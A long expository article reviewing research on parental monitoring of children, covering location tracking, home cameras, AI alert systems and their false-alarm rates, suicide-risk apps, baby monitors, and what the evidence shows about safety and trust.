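Overprotection here means a score on a 16-item questionnaire with statements such as "My parent treats me like a small child". Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the parents who tracked most weren't more anxious in general. They worried more about specific things, namely danger in the world, being apart from their child and uncertainty. These links are weak. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in how often parents tracked, so parents who see the world as equally dangerous can still differ widely in how much they track. The researchers had also not planned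 the analyses of these specific worries in advance, so those analyses need repeating.

Boele and colleagues write in their discussion that both parents and adolescents saw parents who tracked their children frequently as more overprotective. That holds for tracking school and money, but for location, only the parents' answers showed it. Teenagers may hardly notice their phone reporting their location, and so may not consider it smothering, whereas they would easily notice a parent asking about every grade.

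The adolescents whose parents tracked them more often weren't more anxious or depressed and didn't feel less free to run their own lives. This should reassure parents a little, but the survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show what tracking causes. Tracking may upset some teenagers and comfort others, or parents may track less when a child seems unhappy, and either could leave the average difference near zero. The analysis also compared teenagers only by how often their parents tracked them. It didn't separate out those who had said tracking was not okay, whom we would most expect it to harm. Research on harm from other kinds of monitoring hasn't always found the same result.

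Secret tracking seems to have been rare. In April 2025, 271 of the adolescents said how often they believed their parents tracked them, and about half gave the same frequency as their parents. When the answers differed, adolescents often gave a higher frequency than their parents did. Depending on the kind of tracking, between 4% and 7% thought their parents didn't track them when the parents said they did.

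### Jokes, excuses and second phones

*Intimate surveillance of the ordinary* (Dereymaeker, De Leyn and colleagues, 2026) uses focus groups to examine what teenagers mean when they say tracking is okay, which a survey count can't show. Dereymaeker also led the Flemish survey of parents. Between January and March 2025, the researchers held 21 focus groups in Belgium with 147 pupils aged 13 to 16, about two thirds of them girls. Most shared their location with parents, friends or both, using Apple's Find My, the family tracking app Life360, or the map in Snapchat.

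The pupils generally felt that tracking was "not a big deal" as long as it stayed within limits that families and friends seldom spell out. They thought only close and trusted people should have access, and that those people should look only now and then, when somebody is late or doesn't answer the phone. What they see should confirm what they already expected, such as that a child is on the usual route to school. The pupils disliked parents using location to check whether they had kept to an agreement, which felt like control and a lack of trust.

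By these standards, a curfew detector is almost exactly the wrong product, because it exists to check on an agreement and sends a message only when the teenager is somewhere unexpected. A notice that a child has come home from school would be much easier to accept, even from the same camera. This is an inference, since the researchers didn't ask about cameras, but it fits the teenagers in 2014 who would settle for a text log.

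When somebody oversteps, the pupils often jokingly call them a "stalker". Eva, 13, called her grandmother a "little stalker" for asking about places she had seen on the Snapchat map. It's an affectionate way to tell an adult to back off, and it lets both sides pretend nothing serious has happened.

Teenagers can also turn the tracking off, and they routinely do so with friends. Chloe, 15, pauses her location because her best friend checks it every 20 minutes and then rings her to talk about a boy. Turning it off is controversial with parents, so pupils who want to be somewhere they shouldn't be look for a way round. Some make excuses for why their location is off and count on their parents not knowing much about phones. Others disable the internet connection so that the Snapchat map keeps showing where they were last active, or leave the phone at a friend's house. A few use two phones. Some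 of the old excuses no longer work, because Snapchat and Life360 also show how much battery is left.

The pupils knew that their parents would see leaving the phone at a friend's house as a serious breach of trust if they found out. The pupils described it as a necessary way to claim some independence. Both the parents and the pupils may be right, but it is bad for safety because the parent sees the phone's location at the friend's house and stops worrying while the teenager is out at night without it.

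Cameras are usually harder to evade unnoticed than location tracking. A determined teenager can get around tracking without any change to the family's rules, for example by leaving the phone at a friend's house. Getting past a camera means avoiding its field of view, covering it, unplugging it or finding another way out, and parents can notice most of these more easily than a phone that has lost its signal. A camera that covers every door mostly removes the option of quiet evasion, so it may lead to open conflict instead.

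Parents and teenagers disagreed partly about danger. The pupils largely shared their parents' sense that the world is risky, particularly for girls, but doubted some of the details. Alina, 14, likes to walk along the canal near her home. Her parents warn her that somebody will jump out of the bushes, and she tells them she can defend herself "better than August", her brother. Others ridiculed the idea that a kidnapper would let them keep their phone. Dereymaeker and colleagues also point out a problem with the pupils' position, because tracking is of little use in an emergency if parents look only rarely, and only to confirm what they expect. Many pupils still felt safer with tracking on.

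### When a child can't say no

Three quarters of the Dutch adolescents found location tracking at least a little okay. That may not amount to agreement, because most live in a parent's house and many presumably have a phone that a parent pays for.

A teenager who ticks "okay a little" on a questionnaire may be accepting tracking reluctantly. In the Belgian groups, a 15-year-old boy, Léon, was asked whether his mother could have his location when he went on to further study. He said yes, if she really wanted it, because "I can't say no, you know?" He said he would argue, but would find it hard to refuse if she insisted. The rest of the group was surprised. Other participants generally felt that parents could impose tracking because they were parents, much as some of the Estonian children saw it as a parent's right. A few shared their location to regain lost trust, and they disliked it.

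Teenagers seem to have their own views on monitoring and not to be simply resigned to it, since they accept some kinds and object to others. In the Dutch survey, 28.2% of adolescents found it totally okay for parents to track all three areas, 3.1% found all three a little okay, and 0.8% rejected all three. The remaining 68% or so gave different answers for different areas. The teenagers whom Cranor and colleagues interviewed defended the privacy of their text messages but granted that parents should respect only some degree of privacy. Most teenagers in the 2014 lock study objected to photographs.

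Some teenagers even suggest location sharing themselves. Amber, 14, told the Belgian researchers that sharing her location with her parents was her own idea, so that they would see straight away if something happened. Billie, 15, would usually rather have it off but understands why her mother wants it on when Billie takes a bus after dark and then has to walk. Lena's father watches her location because "otherwise he can't sleep". She allows it as a kindness to him, and it would be condescending to treat that as submission.

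The reply shows that teenagers have real opinions, but not that they could act on them. Léon can tell a reasonable request from an unreasonable one and still be unable to refuse his mother. The strongest evidence is how the same pupils handle tracking by friends. They use much the same technology, often the same app, but switch it off after an argument or when somebody looks too often. With parents they make excuses or leave the phone behind, and they wouldn't need a second phone if they had really agreed to the tracking and could withdraw.

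A teenager's acceptance of a kind of monitoring is fairly good evidence that it doesn't feel very intrusive, but weak evidence that they have given permission for it. The evidence of permission is even weaker for home cameras, because a teenager can at least switch off a phone.

Parents who want to know which kind of acceptance they have could sincerely offer to turn the monitoring off for a month. Amber would probably ask her parents to turn it back on.

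## Does it matter that software does the watching?

Most of the Belgian teenagers could tolerate tracking as long as their parents checked only occasionally. Software could do nearly all of the checking. A device in the hallway could run all day and alert the parent only if a smoke alarm sounded or somebody broke a window, so on an ordinary day nobody would watch or listen to the child. On this view, a parent who cares about both safety and privacy should prefer software to a live video feed, because they learn the one fact they need without seeing the rest of the child's afternoon.

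The opposite argument starts from the fact that children have always had a good deal of privacy because parents get tired, go to work and lose interest. Software can process every minute in every room and compare it with the past three months. Its output may be a claim about a child's mood or behaviour that no parent could have reached by glancing in occasionally, so the parent might know more about the child despite seeing less of them.

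Each argument is fairly accurate for some possible system. Which one applies to a particular home depends on how narrow the alerts are and what happens to the recordings that don't trigger an alert.

### Alerts instead of a live picture

Google's *Learn about sound detection for speakers & displays* describes a narrow system that is already on sale. When a smart speaker or display detects a smoke alarm, a carbon monoxide alarm or breaking glass, the parent gets a notice on their phone. If a 13-year-old is home alone playing video games, the parent gets no notice of that or of anything he says to his friends over the headset.

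Audio Analytic, a sound recognition company, made the case for this kind of product in an article written from a parent's point of view. The parent's son is home alone, wearing headphones, and may not hear the carbon monoxide alarm over his game. The parent doesn't want to invade his privacy by pointing the security cameras indoors, and thinks that calling him every 15 minutes would be impractical and show little trust. The company also surveyed 6,000 consumers in the US and the UK. Of those with children under 16, 75% said they would let a smart home tell them what their children were doing when home alone.

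That figure is less useful than it seems. The company had a commercial interest, and "what their children are doing" covers far more than a smoke alarm does. The figure also doesn't show whether parents would accept alerts in place of live video. Researchers don't seem to have compared the two either, with parents or with children.

Many parents would probably take both the alerts and the video. If a camera also saves clips and offers a live picture, alert-only monitoring depends on the parent keeping a promise, like P6's plan to look only when needed. A manufacturer could enforce the promise by leaving out the live picture and immediately deleting any footage that didn't cause an alert.

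Even then, the child might still feel watched. One of the UK domestic workers in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* said of constant monitoring, "You start to act for the camera, not for yourself." A child looking at a camera can't tell whether a parent, a program or nobody is watching. A speaker that reacts only to alarms may be easier to forget about, though this is a guess.

### Silence as a sign of mischief

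Google's patent *Monitoring and reporting household activities in the smart home* (Fadell, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2018) describes a much more ambitious system, which would detect a child in a room without an adult, listen for whispering or silence, and report "potential mischief". In the longer description, the system would also check that the child is moving about, presumably because a silent child who isn't moving may be asleep. It could notify the parent or warn the child aloud through a smoke detector.

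This patent, which Google applied for in 2015, is a proposal and not a product. A patent protects an idea whether or not anyone builds it. The AI descriptions Google now offers for its cameras cover things people can see or hear, as in "dog barking and digging in garden".

Parents of small children already make the same inference, and they are often right. But a father who notices that the playroom has gone quiet will usually go and look, and within a minute he knows whether his child has drawn on the wall. The proposed system could make the inference while he is at work and store it for later reports.

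The patent also covers emotions. In one example, Sue cries both when she is happy and when she is sad, so the system would check whether she is also smiling. To detect bullying, it would listen for name-calling and raised voices and identify who is in the room. Another process would measure how long somebody brushes their teeth. The system could also combine its findings into a record that no parent could compile alone. A sample screen shows a pie chart of how a household member called Allie spends her time, with her internet use broken down further.

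Mischief is also hard for software to detect. Two people watching a video of a child falling downstairs will agree that the child fell, but whether a child is up to mischief depends on the rules of the house and what the child is trying to do. Fadell and colleagues partly recognise this by suggesting exceptions for quiet activities such as reading and for rooms such as a study. But children are also quiet when they wrap presents, play hide-and-seek or tell a friend a secret, and nobody could list every innocent reason. A misbehaving child who knew the rule could also avoid detection by humming.

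### What 13 families asked for

The 13 parent-child pairs in *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* had quite different ideas. All the families lived in the United States, and the children were 13 to 15 years old. The sessions took place before the researchers submitted the paper in October 2024.

In the first phase, the researchers interviewed each parent and each child separately for 20 minutes. Participants tried ChatGPT by text, image and voice, and talked about their experience of such tools and any worries about safety. A week later, each pair returned for a two-hour session about AI agents, systems that could remember things and act on their own. Parents and children each imagined what the other would want from an agent. They then worked out what data each idea would need, separately rated how comfortable they were with sharing it, and drew up rules together.

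The families didn't want a single AI in charge of safety. They gave the work to agents with familiar caring roles.

| Agent | Everyday work | Safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Household manager | Emails, chores and schedules | Catching scams, noticing a stove left on, limiting screen time |
| Private tutor | Help with schoolwork | Teaching safe driving and how to spot false news |
| Family therapist | Arguments and difficult feelings | Helping with bullying and unwanted sexual images |

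Only some of these ideas would involve home monitoring. A 15-year-old boy thought an agent could notice an unlocked door or a stove left on, and a mother imagined one spotting "a bottle of pills" near an unconscious teenager. Most of the others concerned messages, purchases and conversations.

Parents wanted to know about some specific dangers. One mother wanted an alert if her child used her online shopping account to buy beer. Another liked the idea of mental health screening because "there's just a lot about my boy's inner world that I won't know." But parents also worried more than their children about how much information the agents would collect. One called AI "creepy" and "invasive" even though she could see its uses, and another feared a leak of the family's financial or travel details. A father said other agents shouldn't automatically get the therapist agent's information.

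The children were generally more willing to confide in an agent, but they wanted to control what reached their parents. Several liked the idea of discussing a problem with it first, then telling their parents in their own way. One girl found it hard to talk to her parents about messages with friends. A 13-year-old boy said that AI wouldn't judge him, though he also told his mother that a talking buddy was "stupid" and he didn't need one.

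Parents accepted that conversations with the therapist could stay private unless a serious risk emerged. The researchers proposed a design based on this, in which parents set the threshold for disclosure. If a child mentioned self-harm, for example, the agent would explain that the parents had to know, help the child prepare to tell them, and inform the parents itself only if the child hadn't done so within an agreed time. If the danger was immediate, it could tell the parents directly.

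In contextual integrity terms, this makes the child the sender again, at least for a while, whereas the curfew alert does not. But a parent who set the threshold at "seems sad" would turn the therapist into an informer, and a child who knew about a threshold for self-harm might avoid the subject.

The participants were also imagining agents that none of them had lived with. Most of the families were middle class or better off. Each child worked out the rules with a parent in the room, and a 14-year-old might ask for more secrecy if the parent weren't listening.

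### Alerts about suicide risk

Software that alerts parents to a child's state of mind already exists for phones. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* mentions Bark, an app that alerts parents to profanity, sexting or signs of depression in a child's messages. MMGuardian, a similar paid app, scans the texts, social media and web browsing on a child's phone and alerts parents to a possible risk of suicide. Neither app uses a camera in the home, but in both cases the software goes through everything and alerts parents only to what it flags.

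Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, surveyed 217 US parents who had just received a suicide risk alert. They recruited the parents through the app between December 2022 and June 2023, and most completed the survey within two days of the alert. Women made up 84% of the sample. The children were 14 on average, and about three quarters had already had mental health treatment or support.

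This alert was how 32% of the parents first learned that their child might be at risk of suicide or self-harm. That is a strong point in favour of such software, because many young people never tell their parents. Most parents responded gently, telling the child they loved them or asking to hear more, and 76% asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Nearly a third restricted the child's use of a phone or other device. Burke and colleagues warn that a child could see this as a punishment for being at risk and say less next time.

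About 62% of the parents thought the alert had improved their relationship with the child overall, and 35% saw no effect. But about a quarter said it had harmed the child's trust in them. A mother might feel closer to her daughter after a long talk about self-harm, while the daughter trusts her less after finding out that an app reads her messages. The researchers suggest the damage may be worse if the child didn't know how much the app monitored.

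The true figure for lost trust could be higher or lower, because the researchers asked only parents. They also asked very soon after the alert, when a parent who had just had a frightening but tender conversation might be too hopeful about its effects. They didn't compare these parents with others who learned of the risk in some other way, so the alert may not have caused all the good or harm.

The survey also can't show how families cope with false alarms. Burke and colleagues were studying worried parents, so they reasonably excluded those who felt no concern after reading the alert, but this must have removed many of the families in which the software was plainly wrong. The company deliberately makes the alerts sensitive, so some flag slang or a message about somebody else, and no independent researchers have validated them. Parents estimated that they had received about 15 suicide alerts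 on average since subscribing, and at least one reported 200.

### One emergency in 10,000 clips

When emergencies are rare, software that seems accurate can still send far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that a home camera records 10,000 clips and only one shows a real emergency. If the software detects 95% of emergencies and wrongly sends an alert for 1% of the other clips, the parent gets about 100 false alerts (1% of 9,999) for each true one.

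The result changes if the software looks for something more common. The second row of the table applies the same error rates to a broken house rule that appears in one in every 100 clips.

| What the software looks for | Real cases in 10,000 clips | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An emergency | 1 | 0.95 on average | About 100 | About 1% |
| A broken house rule | 100 | 95 | 99 | About 49% |

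If the camera records 50 clips a day, it takes 200 days to record 10,000 clips, and the parent gets a false emergency alert about every other day. Catching every emergency instead of 95% of them would barely raise the share of alerts that are true, because the 100 false alerts would remain. For half of the alerts to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one clip in 10,500.

A parent will probably stop reacting to alerts after the first few weeks, and may then ignore the one that matters. A parent who keeps believing every alert will have a miserable six months. Parents can also trust the system too much when it sends no alert. If they then stop checking on their child, they will miss one emergency in 20 that they might otherwise have noticed.

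False alarms reduce the privacy that software monitoring is supposed to give a child, because the parent checks the camera each time. A hundred ten-second checks take only about 17 minutes in total, a small burden if the system could save the child's life, but they also mean that the parent has watched the child a hundred times unannounced.

False alerts are worse for a child when they contain an accusation. In the example, an alert about a rare and serious act, such as hurting a younger sibling, would almost certainly be wrong, while an alert about a commonly broken rule would be right about half the time. Parents may easily trust the serious alert more, because a serious accusation is harder to dismiss. The errors may also affect the same child repeatedly. Two brothers who wrestle every afternoon could set off the same false alert each time, and after ten alerts a parent might start to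 believe it.

### How well models judge home video

In published tests, error rates were much higher than in the example. *SmartHome-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six AI models could tell if home camera clips showed something abnormal. The 1,203 clips came from public sources such as YouTube, and their categories included baby monitoring and kid monitoring. Several of the researchers worked at Wyze, a camera company.

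With a plain instruction, Gemini 1.5 Pro caught only 26% of the abnormal clips. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 81% but was wrong in 30% of the cases it flagged. The best single result came from giving Claude a list of rules and having it review its first answer. It caught 82% of the abnormal clips and classified about 79% of all clips correctly.

*ALARM* (2025), which used the same videos, lists 554 normal clips and 649 abnormal ones. Claude's best result therefore means roughly 136 false alarms, or about a quarter of the normal clips. At that rate, the family in the example would get about 2,500 false alerts instead of 100. The rate would probably be lower in a real home, because hours of an empty hallway are easier to judge than clips that somebody thought worth uploading. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones are more capable.

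People don't always agree on the right answer either. The human reviewers couldn't reach a consensus on 91 of the clips, and the benchmark counted all of these as abnormal. *ALARM* gives the example of an expert's rule that treats any unsupervised child outside the home as an anomaly. The rule makes sense for a two-year-old but not for a 15-year-old, so a system could follow it perfectly and still send many useless alerts.

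Newer tests still show many errors. *OpenHome* (2026) tested 32 models on 2,254 questions about home camera videos, and five of the open-weight Qwen models answered between 47.8% and 52.0% of them correctly. The largest of the five was more than 40 times the size of the smallest but scored only about four points higher. The questions were of many kinds and did not test alarms, so the scores can't be converted into a false alarm rate.

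Replacing the camera with simpler sensors protects privacy better but gives the software less information. *SmartBench* (Zou, 2026) tested models on records from smart home devices instead of video. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 66.1% accurate on problems that didn't depend on context and 57.8% on those that did. Alerts about children would often depend on context, since an open back door means something different at 4 p.m. than at 4 a.m.

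An alert also has to come in time. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 438 artificial videos of household robots doing dangerous things. The models often missed crucial objects and were poor at judging when events happened. The videos weren't of children, but a late warning about a pan of hot oil would be useless for protecting a child too.

Software can catch far more when it is told exactly what to look for, as Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues found in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (2026). They gave a small Gemini model three-second clips from public surveillance videos. With a general instruction to find anomalies, it caught about 4% of them and raised no false alarms. When the researchers added a list of specific events, such as fighting, it caught 53%, and 19% of its alerts were false. Public cameras differ from home cameras, but the result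 supports using a short list of named events rather than a general search for anything odd. A short list is also better for privacy, because the child can know what is on it.

Parents may soon write their own lists of what an AI camera should look for. In *Gensors* (2025), 12 people tested a tool that helps users describe this in ordinary language. A parent could use a similar tool to ask for alerts only about falls and fire, or just as easily for an alert whenever their daughter looks upset.

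### When the alert is wrong about the child

Some home systems have made oddly specific mistakes. Android Authority reported on a man whose Google Home system reported seeing "Michael" over two days. He had never entered that name, and the actions the system described were his own. Another user said his system reported that his friend David had visited and vacuumed the living room. *Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room* describes an alert about a person in the family room when the camera showed nobody there.

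An adult can laugh it off when the software reports a nonexistent person vacuuming, but it is much worse for a 12-year-old if the software mistakenly tells their mother "Child takes money from purse", especially if the child has taken money before. A written description sounds more certain than "motion detected", and it gives the parent an account of what happened before they have seen anything.

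The most private system could make this worse. If it sends one sentence and deletes the video, the child has no way to prove that the sentence is wrong. A saved clip might clear the child, but the parent would have to watch it. A reasonable compromise would be to save video only when there is an alert, let the child see it too, and delete it once parent and child have settled the matter. The parent could also ask the child what happened before opening the clip, as they would after hearing a crash from the next room.

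## Does monitoring keep children safer, and what does it cost them?

Parents who put up with false alerts presumably think monitoring keeps their child safer. That could mean that it prevents injuries and crimes, brings help sooner once something has gone wrong, or only helps the parent worry less. Live video of a toddler, for example, can calm a father at work without making the child less likely to climb the bookcase. Monitoring might also change how a child grows up and how much parent and child trust each other.

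Researchers don't seem to have compared injuries in homes with and without cameras. In *Data-Driven Parenting*, Hertog, Weinstein and Zhao reviewed research on monitoring technology more broadly, including screen-time controls and location tracking. They found limited evidence that it keeps children safe or helps parents feel secure, and concluded that the risks to trust and self-control are "pronounced". Much of the research they cite for those risks is about phone and internet restrictions, so the evidence against home cameras is also largely indirect.

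### Babies

A baby needs little privacy from its parents. The danger they fear most is sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), or cot death, which is the unexplained death of a baby, usually during sleep. If monitoring prevents deaths at any age, we might expect it to prevent them in infancy.

Paediatricians have not found that monitoring keeps children safer. In its 2022 guidance on safe sleep, the American Academy of Pediatrics advises parents not to use home heartbeat and breathing monitors to reduce the risk of SIDS (cot death). The evidence supports the Mumsnet mother who wrote that a monitor doesn't prevent cot death. Doctors still prescribe these monitors for some babies with certain medical problems. For other babies, the academy recommends putting the baby to sleep on its back, on a firm, flat surface with no loose bedding.

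One reason for this advice is a 2001 American study by Ramanathan and colleagues, *Cardiorespiratory Events Recorded on Home Monitors*. They monitored 1,079 babies at home and found that pauses in breathing and slow heartbeats long enough to set off an ordinary alarm were common even in healthy babies. Extreme events were common only in premature babies, and happened at too young an age to look like the immediate cause of most cot deaths. A monitor could therefore wake parents many times without detecting the start of a cot death.

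SIDS kills roughly 4 in 10,000 babies in the United States. To have an 80% chance of showing that a monitor halved that rate, a trial would need about 118,000 babies with the monitor and as many without it. No one has run such a trial, so a small benefit remains possible, but sellers have no evidence for claiming one.

Consumer devices have also had trouble measuring accurately. *Accuracy of Pulse Oximetry-Based Home Baby Monitors* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2018) tested two foot-worn monitors on 30 babies in hospital. The Owlet Smart Sock 2 detected low oxygen inconsistently, and the Baby Vida never detected it. In 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a newer Owlet sock for showing parents a healthy baby's pulse and oxygen level, which is different from preventing SIDS.

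A camera over the cot measures less than a sensor sock does, but a parent two floors away can use it to notice that the baby is crying or has pulled a blanket over its face. Hertog and colleagues think babies and young children may benefit from monitoring until they can look after themselves. That's plausible, but their argument is about how children develop, and they cite no trial. The main risk is that a reassured parent becomes less careful about the bedding.

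### School-age children, and children who wander

For a child of seven or ten, the dangers are mostly burns, falls, water and traffic. Remote supervision can help only if the parent sees the danger in time and can do something about it. A mother who sees her ten-year-old leave a pan of oil on a hot stove can tell him through the camera to turn it off. But a three-year-old may not understand her, and she can't lift a child out of the bath remotely. Drowning is quick and often silent, so American paediatricians advise that an adult stay within arm's reach of a toddler in or near water, which a parent watching by camera can't do.

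The case for monitoring is much stronger for children who wander off, because their parents fear a specific danger that has often already occurred. For *Occurrence and Family Impact of Elopement in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorders* (2012), Anderson and colleagues surveyed the families of 1,218 autistic children in the United States. Parents reported that 49% of the children had tried to leave a safe place at least once after the age of four, and that 26% had gone missing long enough to cause concern. Of the children who went missing, 24% had been in danger of drowning and 65% in danger from traffic.

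Evidence on the devices is thinner. In *Wandering by Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2020), McLaughlin and colleagues surveyed parents of autistic children about electronic trackers, and parents who used them reported a better quality of life. That matters a lot to families who hardly dare to sleep. But parents who found a tracker useless may have stopped using it or ignored the survey, and parents' accounts can't show how many injuries the trackers prevented. No trial seems to have given trackers to some families but not others and compared how long their children were missing.

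An early warning seems to matter at least as much as knowing the child's location. A child walking at 4.5 km an hour covers 75 metres in a minute. If a door sensor alerts the parent after one minute, the child is within a circle of about 0.02 square kilometres. If the parent notices after ten minutes, the circle is nearly 1.8 square kilometres, a hundred times as large. A tracker narrows the search area again, provided the child is still wearing it, unlike the Chinese boy who threw his watch. If there is a pond at the end of the garden, neither device is fast enough, and a fence or a high lock would protect the child better.

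### What parents of teenagers know, and how they know it

Parents of teenagers worry more about drinking, drugs, crime and bad company, most of which happen outside the house. Researchers long thought monitoring protected teenagers from these, because many studies found that well-monitored teenagers got into less trouble.

Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, noticed that in most of those studies, researchers had measured how much parents knew about where their children went and whom they saw, and had assumed that parents who knew a lot had been keeping watch. Stattin and Kerr asked 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents where the knowledge came from, and found that it came mainly from what the teenagers told their parents. This was also the source most closely linked to less rule-breaking and less contact with the police, whether parents or children answered the questions.

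This matters for a curfew detector because it can't record what happened while a child was out. Suppose Maya comes home at 23:10. The camera shows her parents the time, but only Maya can tell them that the party got rough and she left early, or that she doesn't want to see those friends again. If she resents the camera and stops talking to her parents, they will still know when she gets home but little else about her evenings out.

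Stattin and Kerr's finding has weaknesses. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall, in *A Historical Overview of the Field*, point out that only one item in the disclosure questionnaire asked whether teenagers told their parents things willingly. Some of what Stattin and Kerr took for free disclosure may have been answers to a parent's questions. The survey also took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether talking to parents improves teenagers' behaviour or whether well-behaved teenagers talk more because they have less to hide.

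Teenagers also tell their parents less as they get older. *The development of parental monitoring during adolescence* combined 31 longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. Teenagers' disclosure fell by 0.15 standard deviations and their secrecy rose by 0.19, while parents' control fell by 0.40 and their knowledge by 0.25, all small to medium changes. So if a father puts up a camera when his son is 13 and finds him less talkative at 15, he can't tell from that alone whether the camera contributed.

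### Deterrence

A camera might also keep teenagers out of trouble even if their parents learn nothing from it. Aks, Schwarz‐Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, give the example of a parent who switches on location tracking and never opens the app. The teenager may still avoid places where they would get into trouble, because they know the parent could look. A visible camera in the hallway could similarly discourage a 16-year-old from bringing beer home.

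Aks and colleagues found only three studies that had measured how much of monitoring's effect comes through parents' knowledge. The best followed 780 American families from the start of sixth grade to the end of eighth. A one-point rise in monitoring went with a 0.29-point rise in knowledge, and a one-point rise in knowledge went with a 0.12-point fall in later substance use. Multiplying the two gives a fall of about 0.035 points through knowledge. The same rise in monitoring went with a further fall of 0.20 points that knowledge did not explain, so knowledge accounted for only 15% of the total (0.035 out of 0.235). For delinquency, knowledge accounted for 34%, though the rest of the effect was too small to be statistically significant.

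Across the three studies, Aks and colleagues give a range of 6% to 34%. They rightly leave out tests in which the two routes pointed in opposite directions, because a percentage makes no sense there, but those tests are important for parents. Among nearly 4,000 American high-school students, those whose parents monitored more used more drugs or alcohol than those whose parents knew just as much but monitored less. Monitoring may have provoked some of the teenagers, or worried parents may have been monitoring those who already drank.

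None of these studies examined cameras. "Monitoring" mostly meant asking questions, setting rules and taking an interest, and the results were mixed. In *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing*, parents' rules helped prevent crime, but their questions had no such benefit and could make things worse for adventurous teenagers and those who got on badly with their parents. In American research that Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe, however, mothers' questions were associated with falling delinquency among young adolescents who spent a lot of time unsupervised or who doubted their parents' authority.

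Asking questions can also get teenagers to talk. *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* compared each family with itself over time and found that when parents asked more, adolescents told them more, and the reverse. Parents who already know from the camera that Maya came in at 23:10 have one less reason to ask how the evening went. If they ask anyway and pretend not to know, she may think they are testing her.

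### When teenagers feel intruded on

The best evidence that intrusion can backfire comes from a Dutch study, *"I Still Haven't Found What I'm Looking For"* (2013). Hawk and colleagues surveyed 497 adolescents, aged 13 at the start, and both of their parents over three years. When adolescents reported more invasion of their privacy, their mothers and fathers reported knowing less about them a year later. Growing secrecy accounted for part of this link for mothers but not for fathers, and the study can't explain the difference.

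Because the loss of knowledge came after the invasion, this is stronger evidence than a single survey. But it isn't an experiment, and a teenager who is drifting away from the family might both feel more invaded and say less the following year. The researchers measured how invaded the teenagers felt, so a plain door sensor that a teenager takes as an accusation might have a large effect, while a camera they hardly notice might have none.

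Covert monitoring seems especially likely to do damage when the child finds out. The Conversation describes Xavier, 15, who skipped a catch-up lesson to play video games and told his father he had gone. His father then showed him a record of his movements on a tablet. Xavier hadn't known he was being tracked, and he said the discovery badly damaged his trust in his father. The father could fairly say that Xavier lied first, but he learned the truth about only one lesson, and his son now knows he can evade the tracking by leaving his phone where he is supposed to be.

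That would leave the father worse off than having no tracker. Hertog and colleagues warn that children may respond to monitoring by taking risks out of sight and telling their parents less, while their parents believe they know more than ever. About a quarter of the parents who received suicide-risk alerts reported that their child's trust suffered afterward.

### What the location studies found

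Research on location tracking is the closest large body of evidence on monitoring by device. *Digital Location Tracking of Children and Adolescents* (2024), a review by Davis and colleagues, found that 33% to 69% of US families used location tracking. Tracking was associated with other parenting behaviors, how families got on and how well adolescents were doing, but researchers had measured all of these at about the same time. Davis and colleagues found much speculation and very little data about privacy and development.

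*Digital location tracking* (Burnell, Andrade and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 729 American adolescents, aged 15 on average. Of the 646 parents who answered, 51% tracked their child's location. Tracked adolescents drank more and had more externalising problems (such as aggression and rule-breaking), but these results depended on who answered the questions and how the researchers analysed the data. Tracking was also linked to more behaviour problems and cannabis use among older adolescents and those who described their parents as less warm and supportive, but these links did not hold once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. The results show no dependable effect in either direction, and Boele and colleagues cite the study as finding no effect on behaviour problems.

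Scientific American reports that another 14% of the parents said they used tracking while their child said the parents didn't, and concludes that these parents were tracking in secret. Some probably were, but others may have set it up when the child got a first phone at 11, and the child may have forgotten.

*Prevalence and Correlates of Digital Location Tracking Among Parents of Teenagers*, a larger American study, used data from 2,736 families with children aged 14 to 17, collected between July 2023 and February 2024. Tracking was on in 76% of families, and 34% of parents checked it every day. Families where parents checked about once a week had more warmth and less conflict than those where parents checked daily and those that rarely or never used tracking. They also had higher incomes and more education. Teenagers whose parents checked several times a day had markedly more behaviour problems.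 Families where the teenager knew about the tracking got on better than those where it was covert.

It would be a mistake to conclude that parents should check once a week. At least three explanations fit the link with behaviour problems:

- Frequent checking makes teenagers angry or secretive, and they behave worse.
- Teenagers who behave badly give their parents good reason to check often.
- Something else, such as a divorce or a move to a rougher area, causes both.

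A single survey can't distinguish between these. Surveying more families would make the estimate of the link more precise, but it wouldn't show which came first. The same problem applies to the reassuring Dutch finding that tracking was not linked to teenagers' well-being.

None of these studies counted accidents, assaults or minutes until help arrived. Hertog and Weinstein (2024) mention in *Parental control apps* that parents can use tracking to find a child quickly and give them a lift after a night out. That is a real benefit and probably a common one. The benefit in a true emergency is less clear. Kaitlin Tiches, a medical librarian at Boston Children's Hospital, told Scientific American that nobody knows how fast a response would be if a parent noticed something wrong. A home camera would help less than a phone here, since it can't show where the teenager went.

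### Does checking calm parents down?

Parents' peace of mind is the benefit with the most direct evidence. In Mott Poll's *Safety or Surveillance* (2026), 95% of parents who tracked their young adult child's location said it helped them worry less. Peace of mind was also the most common reason for tracking (68%), just ahead of emergencies (64%).

In the same poll, 23% of the parents who tracked said it sometimes made them more anxious than reassured. Since 95% and 23% add up to 118%, at least 18% of them must have said both. A mother can truthfully give both answers if she feels better on most evenings, because the phone is where she expects it, and much worse on the one evening when it isn't.

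Alexandre, a 54-year-old baker interviewed by researchers writing in The Conversation, felt reassured when his daughter was where he expected and couldn't stand it when she got round the limits he had set. Before he had the app, he might have thought nothing of a phone being switched off for an hour in the afternoon. Trivedi, reporting on the poll for CNN, quotes a warning that tracking can feed anxiety when a parent has only one piece of information. A camera gives more context than a location on a map, but an alert such as "Person leaves by back door, 23:40" still leaves a parent to guess who left and why.

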